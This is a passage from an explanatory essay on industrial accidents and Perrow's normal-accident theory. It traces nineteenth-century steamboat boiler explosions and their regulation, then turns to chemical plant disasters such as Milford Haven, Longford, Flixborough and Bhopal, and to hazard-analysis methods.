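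Extra time also helps little if people keep misunderstanding the problem. Perrow's book describes the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. Oil seeped from the gash into the pump room, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where its vapour exploded. The crew used water hoses, perhaps not realising that oil was burning, and spread the fire. Later a trained fire crew opened a door and met a series of explosions, caused by three small gas tanks bursting in the heat just inside. They believed the oil was still giving off explosive gas, so they abandoned that part of the ship. The accident lasted several hours, and people were still misunderstanding it near the end.

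Complexity and tight coupling can also make each other worse. Operators who are short of time have to act before they understand, and a wrong action gives them a second problem to diagnose. The usual remedy for lack of time is an automatic device, which is one more part that can fail unnoticed. The switch at Buncefield needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. The supervisors routinely relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full.

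### Why designers choose tight coupling

Dulac and colleagues argue that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Designers choose complex, tightly coupled ones because these often do more and run more efficiently.

Headroom in a vessel costs money to build and is usually empty, so an owner who halves it saves capital. Doubling the filling rate gives more product from the same equipment. A plant that heats one step with waste heat from another saves fuel, but then neither step can run for long without the other. Perrow accepts that some processes may need tight coupling to run most economically and with the highest throughput.

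Perrow gives the example of nuclear reactors. Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. The United States took its design from the navy, whose reactors were smaller and did not have to supply a huge, continuous output. In his view, electricity companies then enlarged the design to an unsafe size to get more cheap power from each plant.

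Coupling can also tighten without anyone deciding to change the design. Buncefield handled four times as much fuel in 2005 as in the late 1960s, partly because it had absorbed the business of a neighbouring terminal that closed in 2002. Spare tank space ran short, and the supervisors moved batches between tanks to prevent overfilling. They sometimes let the level rise past the high alarm, and occasionally past the one above it. According to the Competent Authority, staff also gave priority to two pipelines they did not control, because they feared a financial penalty for slowing or stopping them.

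If owners keep using up their margins in this way, a system could move towards R = 1. The 2020 blackout study reports a conjecture by Carreras and colleagues that electricity grids drive themselves to that point, but adds that how they do so is unclear. Economic pressure is a plausible mechanism. But the average of 0.28 that Dobson and colleagues measured is far below 1, so if R came close to 1 on their utility's grid, it did so only at certain times.

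The owner receives the savings from tight coupling every day, while a serious accident may never happen, and the public suffers part of the harm if it does. These incentives favour tight coupling even where a safer design would be better for society as a whole. Some coupling is hard to justify even on efficiency grounds. Perrow saw no engineering need to keep pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants, where a power failure or a fault in the plant could also affect the pools.

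## Steam boilers: explosions whose causes engineers did not yet understand

Owners of early American steamboats, like later owners of fuel tanks and reactors, gave up safety margins to save time and money, and they also depended on a machine that nobody fully understood. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 230 American steamboats that blew up in the three decades after the first deadly explosion in 1816, 185 of them on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi and the Ohio. The most notorious was the Moselle, whose four boilers burst near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) puts the death toll at 81, but other counts run to 150 or more.

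### How a boiler bursts

A boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water to steam under pressure. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the usual kind on the western rivers as a wrought-iron cylinder 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Two flues carried hot gas through the water inside it. A boat might have up to seven boilers side by side.

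The steam pulls at the wall of the cylinder with a stress that engineers calculate as:

**stress = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × wall thickness)**

In a boiler of this size, the stress is 84 times the steam pressure. It doubles if the pressure doubles or if corrosion eats away half the wall's thickness. A pressure gauge doesn't show corrosion, so a boiler can burst at a pressure it has carried safely for years. Marten, chief engineer of a British company that inspected and insured boilers, thought far more boilers burst this way than from a large rise in pressure (*Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, 1872).

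Marten also explained why boiler explosions are so violent. A small tear at a weak point upsets the balance of forces in the shell, so the same pressure can rip it further. As steam escapes, the pressure on the water drops. The water is still as hot as the steam was, far above its boiling point at the lower pressure, so part of it turns to steam almost at once and causes further damage.

At 140 pounds per square inch, a pressure some steamboats carried, water boils at about 183°C. If the pressure suddenly falls to that of the atmosphere, about 16% of the water becomes steam, which takes up more than 200 times the original volume of all the water. The danger therefore depends on how much hot water a rupture can release at once. Later boilers held their water in many narrow tubes, and *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, attributes their safety to this division, because a rupture was likely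 to stay local.

The boilers on a steamboat were also close enough to destroy one another. Marten found that one boiler in a row seldom exploded without damaging its neighbours, and that as many as five had exploded together. When the steamboat Knoxville blew up at New Orleans in December 1850, two of its four boilers exploded, crushed the flues of the other two and threw them in opposite directions. One of them passed through the cabin of a second steamboat and landed in the ladies' cabin of a third (Bernhardt, 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

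### The feed pump and the stop at the dock

Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois and his co-authors attribute this to the feed pump, which ran off the main drive shaft and so stopped supplying water to the boiler whenever the paddle wheels stopped. The crew kept the fire burning while passengers and freight came aboard, because raising steam again would have taken time. As the water boiled away, it exposed some of the metal that the fire was heating, and that metal overheated and weakened.

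Nobody had planned this interaction. The designer had run the pump off the shaft to avoid adding a separate engine, and the captain who ordered a stop was thinking about passengers. In Perrow's terms, the shaft was a common-mode connection, because propulsion and water supply both depended on it. Steamboat engineers knew from experience that boilers low on water tended to explode, but they did not know why.

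Stopping created a second danger, because a stationary engine uses no steam. Bakewell's *Explosion of the Steamer Redstone* (1852) describes a boat that landed on the Kentucky shore to pick up one passenger. The wind kept it from backing away as usual, so the captain ordered the engineer to go ahead on one wheel. The engine stuck at the point in its stroke where the piston could not turn the crank, and two boilers exploded while the engineer was working the levers. The captain thought the water must have been low. Bakewell answered that no facts supported this, and that steam had built up while everyone expected the engine to start at any moment.

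Bakewell had better evidence about the Moselle, where people had also blamed low water. He examined pieces of two boilers that were still joined together. The lead joints were directly over the fire and tended to melt even in ordinary service, but these were undamaged. He concluded that the water had stood at least three inches above the middle of the boilers, enough to cover the flues or nearly cover them. The concentration of explosions at docks therefore did not reveal their cause, since either low water or excess steam would produce that pattern.

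The "doctor pump" remedied the lack of water. It had its own drive, so it could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped. It came into wide use in the years before 1852. A trade article in the archive of Maritime History of the Great Lakes calls it heavy and clumsy but very efficient. Although the pump added a machine to the boat, it made the boat easier to control because stopping the wheels no longer affected the water supply.

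### The Franklin Institute experiments

On 24 February 1830 a boiler on the Helen McGregor blew up as the boat was about to leave Memphis, and perhaps 60 people died. Congress asked the Secretary of the Treasury, Samuel Ingham, to look for a way to prevent such accidents. Ingham learned from a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, was already investigating. The institute could not afford experiments and had planned only to send out questionnaires and review existing data. Ingham agreed to pay for experiments, which the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache expected to cost about $1,500. This was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

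Bache supervised two groups. One built a glass boiler 14 inches long, in which the experimenters could watch the water, and an iron one three feet long in a brick furnace. Both boilers had thermometers for the water and steam, and a gauge that showed any difference between the indicated and the true water level. The other group, under Walter Johnson, built machines to pull apart samples of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures.

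Between 1831 and 1836 the first group tested the theories of the time about why boilers exploded. One theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded, but the group found that the water did not split.

Many engineers also believed that water pumped into a very hot, nearly dry boiler flashed into steam so quickly that the boiler burst. When the experimenters injected water into hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water.

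Steamboat men in the West also believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could cause an explosion. The group took boilers to an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia and fed in steam gradually until one exploded. A slow rise in pressure was just as deadly as a fast one. At a dock, the pressure could climb for many minutes, and an engineer who held the old belief would see no sign of danger.

The test boilers were far smaller than a steamboat's, but one violent explosion after a slow rise in pressure is enough to show that a sudden rise isn't necessary. The injection result is less certain, because a 32-foot boiler might heat and mix its contents differently.

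The group also examined the devices that were supposed to warn engineers. An engineer checked the water level by opening gauge cocks, small taps at different heights on the boiler, and seeing whether water or steam came out. According to Langlois and colleagues, the institute judged these taps inadequate. A reliable glass gauge became practical only around 1850, when manufacturers developed a glass that steam did not cloud. Another device was a metal alloy plug designed to melt when the boiler grew too hot, releasing steam or setting off an alarm. French law required these plugs on steamboats. The experimenters found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the alloy's ingredients out and change its behaviour. Bache's solution was to enclose the alloy in a tube, where it would be exposed to the heat but not the pressure.

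Few people who ran boilers learned of these results. The institute's journal published the report in instalments, but only 500 separate copies existed. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long extracts. The Knoxville's engineer turned down a pamphlet on explosions the day his boat blew up, saying he understood his business. In 1852, sixteen years after the institute reported, a dying engineer from the steamer Glencoe blamed its explosion on a colleague who had let cold water into nearly dry boilers. Somebody showed Bakewell this testimony as the strongest case against his view. As late as 1866, according to Marten, a jury at Leicester accepted the theory that steam had split into explosive gases, although the boiler's shell appeared to have been weak around its manhole.

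### Marten's record of causes

In 1866, Marten presented British mechanical engineers with a list of every nineteenth-century boiler explosion he could find. The 1,046 explosions had killed 4,076 people and injured 2,903. He could assign a cause to 649 of the explosions.

| Assigned cause | Explosions | Share of the 649 |
|---|---|---|
| Wear, corrosion or deteriorated plates and rivets | 145 | 22% |
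| Excess pressure, as from a wedged or overweighted safety valve | 137 | 21% |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 | 19% |
| Collapse of internal tubes, usually because they were too weak | 119 | 18% |
| Low water, deposits or bad setting that let the plates overheat | 114 | 18% |
| Outside causes, such as lightning | 9 | 1% |

Wear, bad construction and collapsed tubes together account for 60% of the explosions. In most of these cases the boiler was too weak for its work, and the person tending it could not tell this from the pressure or the water level. On these figures, perfect attention to both would have prevented at most about 40% of the explosions.

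An explosion at Wednesbury in 1862 shows how such a weakness could develop. The bottom of the boiler curved upwards in the middle but had a flat ring about a foot wide around the edge. Every change of pressure made the ring spring up and down, bending the angle iron that joined the bottom to the sides. Eventually the iron gave way all round, and the top and sides flew into the air in one piece. Marten argued that the bottom would have been much more rigid if the curve had started directly from the angle iron.

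Marten warned that the causes he assigned were "no doubt incorrect in many cases". Newspapers described the destruction at length but usually left out the boiler's dimensions and pressure. Investigators easily confused the first tear with later damage. His list also missed most explosions of haystack boilers, squat vessels up to 20 feet across, which he thought had perhaps exploded more often than any other kind. They generally stood alone at collieries, where an explosion seldom did enough harm to attract attention. The list's average of about four deaths per explosion is therefore probably too high. Only 320 of the boilers were on ships or boats, so the proportions may also be wrong for steamboats.

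### The laws of 1838 and 1852

The Moselle disaster led Congress to pass the first federal safety regulation in the United States. The law of 1838 required inspections twice a year but set no standards for them. The inspector's only income from the work was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had little money to pay damages.

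In 1852 Congress passed a much stronger law. It limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required an adequate supply of feed water, iron plates stamped by quality, and a safety valve in a locked case that the crew could not tamper with. Government inspectors licensed the engineers, some of whom had served apprenticeships of only three months. Inspectors also had to test every boiler once a year by filling it with cold water at one and a half times its working pressure. A boiler that failed the test did little harm, because cold water does not flash to steam. A boiler that passed could lose up to a third of its strength without bursting at its working pressure.

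To judge the laws, Langlois and colleagues estimated the annual number of explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Averages of their rates, given here per 100 million person-miles, show a long decline.

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 |
| 1833–37 | 2.3 |
| 1839–43 | 1.0 |
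| 1848–52 | 0.8 |
| 1853–57 | 0.2 |

The rate more than halved after the law of 1838, but it had been falling about as fast before then. After adjusting for this trend, the age of the fleet and the number of people each boat carried, the 1838 law had no detectable effect. The 1852 law did have one by the same method, with explosions about 65% less frequent from 1853 onwards than they would otherwise have been.

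The paper also projects the earlier pattern forward. The projection for 1853 was 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles, while the actual rate was 0.22. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a projected rate of 0.37 and an actual rate of 0.22. The paper is a first draft and has two discrepancies that don't affect its main result. Its tables give slightly different actual rates for 1854 and 1856, and one test statistic, for a change in the pattern after 1852, is reported as 5.3 but should be about 3.9 by the paper's own figures. Both values exceed the paper's threshold of 2.7.

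The law may not have caused the whole drop. Doctor pumps, glass gauges and stronger wrought-iron boiler ends all spread in the few years before 1852, and the patent commissioner's report had just reached a wide audience. The paper also tested 1848 and 1850 as false dates for the law and found no significant effect, which suggests that something did change around 1852. It gives most of the credit to the pressure tests, but new equipment that spread gradually could still have contributed.

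The paper's introduction suggests that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but its figures give this little support. The rate had roughly halved by the mid-1830s, before the Franklin Institute published its conclusions, and few rivermen read them for another decade. The early improvement more likely came from boilermakers and crews learning by trial and error.

Inspection did not end the explosions either. A few years into the new law, Scientific American's *Mississippi Explosions* reported that inspectors had kept explosions very rare for three years, but that explosions were again frequent and disastrous. It suggested that something was wrong with how officials were enforcing the law.

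The government's Evans safety guard also failed. The device, which grew out of Bache's work on alloys, automatically warned the engineer when a boiler overheated. The Treasury Department had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855 to protect against careless engineers. According to Bernhardt, it apparently worked badly, and the engineers resented it as a threat to their control over their machinery. Their resistance had ended its use by the early 1860s.

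### Were boiler explosions normal accidents?

Boilers certainly met one of Perrow's two conditions, tight coupling. Once the first tear opened, nobody could stop the explosion, and a burst in one boiler could wreck the next before the crew knew what had happened. The stages before the tear were often slower. Corrosion took months or years, and the water level in a boiler fell over minutes while the boat was docked. The crew had time to act then, but they did not know what to look for.

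The interactions were mostly linear. If a plate wears thin or somebody wedges a safety valve shut, the boiler bursts through a sequence of events that is easy to follow for anyone who knows how iron and steam behave. Most of Marten's cases are therefore component failure accidents, like Perrow's example of the crane load that falls on a boiler. The feed pump comes closest to a complex interaction because it connected two functions without the crew noticing, but this was a single connection, and adding one pump removed it.

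This verdict can be disputed, because complexity in Perrow's sense depends partly on what operators can understand, and in 1830 nobody understood boilers. By that standard boilers were complex and became linear as knowledge improved, as Perrow thinks most systems do. But "complex" then describes two different problems. The crew at Three Mile Island faced a combination of mostly familiar faults among thousands of parts. Steamboat boilers had few parts, but engineers did not yet understand how the individual parts behaved. Downer's term "epistemic accident", which he applied to the torn fuselage of the Aloha airliner, fits many boiler explosions better than "normal accident" does.

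The remedies support this distinction. People regained much of their control over boilers through better materials, better designs and regular tests. Explosions became rarer even as builders added pumps, gauges and extra valves, and the boilers remained just as tightly coupled. If complexity had been the main cause, one would expect these additions to have made boats more dangerous. This history does not settle whether accidents in nuclear plants can be prevented.

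### Leveson's comparison with software

Nancy Leveson, who later joined Dulac and Marais in criticising Perrow's theory, compared the history of boilers with that of computer software in an essay from the early 1990s (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). She argued that engineers were again using a powerful technology to control dangerous machinery before they had a science of how that technology fails.

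In her account, engineers quickly learned how steam behaved in an engine's cylinder but were slower to understand boilers. James Watt kept his own engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and campaigned against high pressure as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers adopted it anyway. They relied on safety valves and on lead plugs that were supposed to melt in time, but explosions kept increasing. The designers of these devices understood boilers poorly and assumed that owners and crews would be careful, even though both could make money by overriding the devices. Owners and operators then received most of the blame, and designers very little.

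Pressure may have been less important than Watt believed. Langlois and colleagues report that before 1832 low-pressure boilers, mostly in the East, injured more people than high-pressure ones. Leveson gives stronger evidence that enforced standards reduced deaths. By 1905, after Britain had adopted such standards, boiler explosions killed 14 people there in a year, compared with 383 in the United States. The American population was only about twice as large, which is too small a difference to explain the gap, though the number of boilers might explain some of it.

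She found the same misplaced trust in safety features for software. In one technique, several teams write separate versions of a program, and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where identical parts break down at random and the working ones can outvote a faulty one. Software errors are design errors, and experiments had cast doubt on whether separate versions fail independently. If programmers make the same mistake, the versions will agree on a wrong answer. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, trusted its software enough to remove the usual hardware interlocks. They restored hardware protection only after the machine had given several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

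Leveson accepted the use of both steam and computers, but wanted engineers to test their methods by experiment and keep designs simple in the meantime. Her good example was the shutdown system of a Canadian nuclear plant, which had about 6,000 lines of code and used hardware devices to catch some of its errors. By contrast, the system proposed for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines and several hundred microprocessors, and it combined reactor shutdown with ordinary control.

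Her two examples suggest a limit to the comparison. Johnson's measurements of how heat weakens wrought iron applied to every wrought-iron boiler. Each large program, however, connects its parts in its own way, so understanding one may reveal little about another. Better science can show which methods of writing software work, but the engineers at Sizewell would still have had to understand 100,000 lines of code that had never run in a reactor.

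## Chemical plants: shared heat, hidden states and too many alarms

Chemical engineers understand their pumps, columns and pressure vessels far better than steamboat engineers understood boilers. But every plant connects this equipment differently, and the connections can be harder to understand than the equipment. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, argue that engineers could once work out in advance how the parts of a plant would affect one another, because material went through the equipment in sequence, with few loops, and conditions stayed steady for long periods. Modern plants reuse more heat and material, and their operators change conditions often to run them more economically.

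### Loops that carry trouble backwards

Suppose a reactor gives off heat, and its hot product warms the incoming feed in a heat exchanger, where the two streams flow on opposite sides of a metal wall. If the reactor runs a degree too hot, the product warms the feed more, and the feed makes the reactor hotter still. If each extra degree adds another 0.8 of a degree after one trip round the loop, the total rise is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 degrees. The same formula gives the expected size of a cascade of failures. At 0.9 the total rise is 10 degrees, and at 1 or more the reactor keeps getting hotter until something else limits it.

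Recycle streams work in a similar way. Many reactors convert only part of their feed, so a separator returns the rest to the start, along with any impurity it fails to remove. Suppose an impurity enters at 1 kilogram an hour and 95% of the impurity leaving the reactor comes back. The reactor then receives 20 kilograms an hour. If somebody adjusts the separator and 98% comes back, the reactor eventually receives 50 kilograms an hour, although the feed has not changed. An operator whose reactor is performing badly has little reason to suspect equipment downstream of it. The impurity level takes about 34 trips round the loop to rise halfway to its new value. If each trip takes 15 minutes, that is more than eight hours, so a different shift may have to deal with the result.

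### Vessels nobody can see into

Many instruments on a pressure vessel measure one quantity and calculate another from it. A common type of level gauge measures the pressure at the bottom of the liquid and calculates the depth from an assumed density. If the gauge is set for 800 kilograms per cubic metre, but a disturbance upstream has filled the vessel with a lighter liquid of 600 kilograms per cubic metre, the gauge shows 3 metres when the liquid is 4 metres deep. A technician who tests the gauge will find no fault, because it is working properly.

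A control computer has the same limited information. Leveson and Stephanopoulos recount an accident at an English plant that the safety engineer Trevor Kletz had described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that removed the reactor's heat. If it detected a fault anywhere in the plant, it was supposed to sound an alarm and leave its controls unchanged. It received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water, so it held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, and its relief valve discharged the contents into the air.

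Leveson and Stephanopoulos consider this an accident without any component failure, because the software and the equipment all did what their designers specified. Perrow could answer that he counts design and procedures as components, and that the rule about faults was a bad design. But the rule was sensible for a plant running steadily and became dangerous only in the few minutes when the reactor needed more cooling, so a programmer who checked it by itself would probably have approved it.

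### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

The accident at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales began with a thunderstorm on a Sunday morning. Lightning started a fire at the crude oil distillation unit, which staff then shut down. The storm also disturbed several units that depended on the distillation unit. By the end of the morning staff had shut down all of these except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the attempt to keep the cracker running among the failures that led to the explosion.

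A valve at the outlet of one vessel had shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel until it was full. The liquid then escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, a burner for unwanted gas. On the way it entered a drum meant to catch only small amounts of liquid. The drum could not hold it all, and when liquid broke through, the outlet pipe gave way. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source some 110 metres away and exploded. The explosion, about five hours after the upset began, also disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the remaining fires burn. They burned until Tuesday evening.

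In its full 1997 investigation report, the regulator counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Two operators had to deal with them. If an operator needs 30 seconds to read, understand and respond to an alarm, two operators can handle 44 in 11 minutes. If they had picked alarms at random, they would have had about a one-in-six chance of handling the most important one.

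The plant had so many alarms partly because its units were connected. A disturbance in one unit can push the temperature, pressure and flow of the streams it shares with other units outside their limits. Even when every alarm is correct, operators can learn little from them about where the trouble started. Engineers usually add alarms one at a time, each for a good reason, and may never see them all go off at once.

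Nobody could have predicted that lightning would strike when that particular valve was about to stick. Most of the other failures were ordinary and avoidable. HSE found that the company had maintained its equipment and instruments poorly and had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process. An overview comparing the flow into and out of the vessel would have shown that it was filling, whatever had blocked the outlet. The false valve reading resembles the misleading light at Three Mile Island, but the crew at Milford Haven had hours to shut the unit down and could have done so without knowing which valve was at fault.

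### Longford, 25 September 1998

Esso's gas plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, processed natural gas from wells in the Bass Strait. In gas plant 1, the oldest of three on the site, cold "lean" oil absorbed the heavier hydrocarbons from the gas and became "rich" oil. The plant then heated the rich oil to drive the hydrocarbons off, and the hot lean oil that remained heated other equipment as it circulated back to the gas. If the oil stopped circulating, the plant lost both its means of absorbing hydrocarbons and a source of heat.

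A valve that helped control the temperature in one absorber was faulty, so operators were regulating the flow by hand through a bypass. *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (Hopkins, 2003) reports that somebody operated the bypass incorrectly. Cold liquid hydrocarbons, or condensate, rose in the absorber beyond the range of its level instrument and spilled into the rich oil. As the pressure on the mixture fell, part of the condensate boiled, which cooled the rest. Meanwhile, the level in an oil tank rose, so an automatic controller cut the flow from some of the lean oil pumps. A safety device that protected those pumps against low flow then shut them down, and soon the oil stopped circulating.

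Within five minutes there was no oil left in the stream, only condensate. Simulations later suggested that parts of the plant cooled to about −48°C. Ice formed on the outside of two heat exchangers, one of which was leaking. Shortly after 11 a.m., staff decided to shut down the plant. They also decided to bring back the warm oil to try to stop the leak.

Steel normally stretches before it breaks, but at very low temperatures a crack can run through it with almost no stretching. Tests on metal from the second exchanger, which burst, found it completely brittle at −50°C and mostly brittle at −30°C. Internal pressure alone would not have broken it at −48°C. It broke because the warm oil heated some of the steel, which expanded against the part that was still cold, and a temperature difference of about 20°C was enough to do this. As at Three Mile Island, the operators made the situation worse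 by doing something that made sense for the problem they thought they had.

The exchanger burst at about 12:26 p.m., and the gas cloud probably reached a set of fired heaters 170 metres away within a minute. Two workers died and eight were injured. The fire burned beneath a junction of pipes, several of which failed and fed it. The fuel in the immediate area would have burned for two hours at most, but the three gas plants shared many pipes, and staff needed about two and a half days to close them all off. A manager told firefighters that he had no plan of the pipework, and that the plant had changed so often that a plan might not help. *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, from the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, estimates that the loss of gas affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses.

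The crew had plenty of time compared with the operators at Three Mile Island. They could see ice on the equipment more than an hour before the rupture. The people gathered around the leaking exchanger had more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford, but they had learned how the plant ran when it was warm, and none of them recognised the danger.

### What Esso knew

The Royal Commission that investigated the explosion blamed Esso for failing to give its employees the knowledge they needed, while Esso blamed mistakes by the operators. The company's operating manual for gas plant 1 did not mention the loss of lean oil flow or give the lowest safe temperature for the exchangers. Esso's operations manager said he had not known that the loss of flow was a hazard.

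Hopkins, who had been an expert witness at the inquiry, traced the causes further back, asking of each condition whether the explosion would probably have happened without it. Esso had moved its engineers from Longford to Melbourne in 1992 to save money, so nobody on the site was qualified to warn against restarting the warm oil. Without engineers to correct problems with the plant, operators routinely ran it with alarms sounding and stopped taking much notice of them. Because Esso measured safety by counting injuries that kept people off work, it gave priority to repairs that would prevent slips and falls, and left the absorber's valve unrepaired for two weeks. The Commission, however, found that Esso's maintenance practices had not contributed to the accident.

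The strongest evidence that Esso could have prevented the accident comes from earlier warnings. A month before, the plant had lost its warm oil flow and ice had formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. Nobody entered this in the incident reporting system, because staff used it mainly for injuries. *Safety and accident analysis*, an essay on Hopkins's book about Longford, points out that Exxon, the parent company, already knew from other incidents that intense cold could make equipment brittle. A 1994 risk assessment had also identified the lack of valves that could isolate sections of the plant in an emergency.

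Operators would have found it hard to foresee how too much liquid in one column could freeze an exchanger elsewhere in the plant. The final danger was much easier to foresee, because many faults can stop a pump. Hopkins bases his answer to Perrow on this difference. Like Dulac and colleagues, he argues that engineers can prepare for a hazard without predicting every chain of events that leads to it. He adds that complexity even helps, because people have many chances to prevent an accident that has many necessary causes.

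The second argument is weaker than the first because it relies on hindsight. Breaking any link would have stopped this explosion, but Hopkins knew which links mattered because the explosion had happened. Before the explosion, Esso had a much longer list of faults, most of which would never contribute to an accident. Planning for the loss of warm oil did not require hindsight, especially after the incident a month earlier.

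### Flixborough and Bhopal

Investigators of the explosion at Flixborough in England found a much simpler cause. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of six reactors at 155°C and under pressure that kept it from boiling. *Flixborough* (Turney, 2014) summarises the official inquiry, which found that staff discovered a long crack in the fifth reactor in March 1974. They removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe supported by scaffolding, without making drawings or calculating the forces on the pipe. On 1 June, while the plant was restarting after another repair, the pipe folded. Tonnes of boiling cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people.

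Flixborough was a component failure accident. Any competent mechanical engineer could have calculated that the pipe would twist under pressure and strain the flexible joints at its ends. But the works engineer had resigned, nobody had replaced him, and the remaining senior staff were chemical engineers who regarded the pipe as a routine plumbing job. His resignation and the cracked reactor were unrelated events that became dangerous in combination, much as failures do in a system accident. Still, calling Flixborough a system accident would stretch Perrow's theory too far, because any plant will sometimes lose an engineer, and the managers knew that the post was vacant.

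In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India and killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by Perrow's figures. Leveson and Stephanopoulos note that the refrigeration, gas scrubber, flare, water sprays, alarms and monitoring instruments were all out of action or ineffective. These six safeguards were not independent. If they had been, and each was unavailable a tenth of the time, all six would have been unavailable together only one-millionth of the time. The company had cut maintenance, hired less qualified staff and turned off the refrigeration to save money, and a shared budget can disable safeguards together just as a shared power supply can. An audit two years earlier had recorded many of these problems, which is good evidence for Perrow's judgement that Bhopal was not a system accident.

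Bhopal did lead him to add to his theory. In *Accidents, Normal*, he observes that hundreds of plants could have caused a similar disaster over several decades, but only one did. A catastrophe requires several conditions at once: a large release, a spark or an unfavorable wind, people nearby with no warning, and a poor emergency response. At Flixborough, the explosion happened on a Saturday, when few people were at work and many townspeople were out shopping. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential but without the other conditions.

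These 17 releases are weak evidence of safety. If each had an independent 16% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. Even if the chance were only 5% each, another 17 releases would have a 58% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. Perrow's observation also makes his theory harder to test with disasters alone, because a plant's operators can lose control completely and harm hardly anyone, and such an event may attract little investigation.

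### Testing the theory on refineries

Researchers can look for support for Perrow's theory in the records of many plants instead of a few famous accidents. Perrow thought Wolf and Berniker's 1999 study of chemical plants supported and extended his theory. In 2001, Frederick Wolf published a follow-up test on petrochemical plants and refineries.

Refineries are useful for such a test because there are many of them and they do similar work, but they differ in more than complexity. Hopkins's book quotes a study of American refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest. Over the years their owners had added, linked and replaced processes, until nobody working there remembered the whole history. If these refineries have more accidents, the reason could be complexity, worn equipment or size.

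Size is a particular problem because both of Perrow's categories of accident are more likely in a bigger plant. A plant with twice as many parts has twice as many that can fail on their own, but roughly four times as many pairs. To support Perrow's theory, a study would therefore have to show that accidents increase faster than the number of parts, or that a larger share involve unexpected interactions, and not just that complex refineries have more accidents. The researcher would also have to classify each accident without being influenced by how complex the refinery was.

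Comparisons based on the accident records may also make some refineries look safer than they were. Perrow argues that petrochemical companies increasingly gave their most dangerous maintenance work to contractors with inexperienced staff, and that the industry's safety statistics left out deaths among those contractors' workers.

Coupling is also hard to assess. Shaba (2015), in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?*, agrees with Perrow that chemical plants are complex but thinks they are less tightly coupled than Perrow claims, because engineers design buffers into them. Perrow, however, treats the need to design buffers in as a sign of tight coupling. Each description fits a different stage of the Longford accident. People had more than an hour to act while the equipment cooled, but nobody could have intervened once the cold steel began to crack.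 A single coupling score for the whole plant would not show this change.

### Finding hazards and designing them out

Engineers try to anticipate such interactions with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes one section of the plant at a time and uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to ask what would happen if the flow, temperature, pressure or level there differed from the design. Asking about "no flow" of lean oil at Longford should have drawn attention to the cold exchangers and led to a rule against restarting the flow of warm oil until the metal had warmed up.

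This approach keeps the work manageable. A plant with 1,000 sections and 20 possible deviations in each gives the team 20,000 questions, far fewer than the combinations of failures that could cause those deviations. Esso had done HAZOPs at gas plants 2 and 3 but postponed one at gas plant 1 indefinitely because of its cost. Hopkins is confident that it would have revealed the danger. But the study depends heavily on who takes part. A team made up only of Longford's operators might have missed the danger, since none of them recognised it on the day, so the study would have needed one of the engineers who had moved away.

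*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that traditional safety tools are based on the assumption that accidents come from failed components, or from deviations that make components fail, and that this assumption has looked doubtful since computers began to control plants in the 1970s. For the English batch reactor, a HAZOP team would probably have considered too little cooling, but might not have asked how the computer would respond to a low oil level in a gearbox. The team could still have protected the reactor with a separate device that increased the cooling whenever the temperature rose. Leveson and Stephanopoulos want engineers to analyse the whole system, including its management and regulators, and to identify the limits it must stay within. Researchers have only recently begun to compare newer tools like this scientifically with the traditional ones.

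A study also goes out of date when somebody changes the plant. Companies therefore require a formal review of each modification, a practice that spread after Flixborough. Turney thinks such a review would almost certainly have prevented that disaster. He also notes that poor control of changes contributed to later accidents, including Milford Haven, and that an engineer's resignation might not trigger a review. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that regulations introduced in Victoria in 2000 required every major hazard site to submit a safety case, a document in which a company shows the regulator how it has identified its hazards and will control them.

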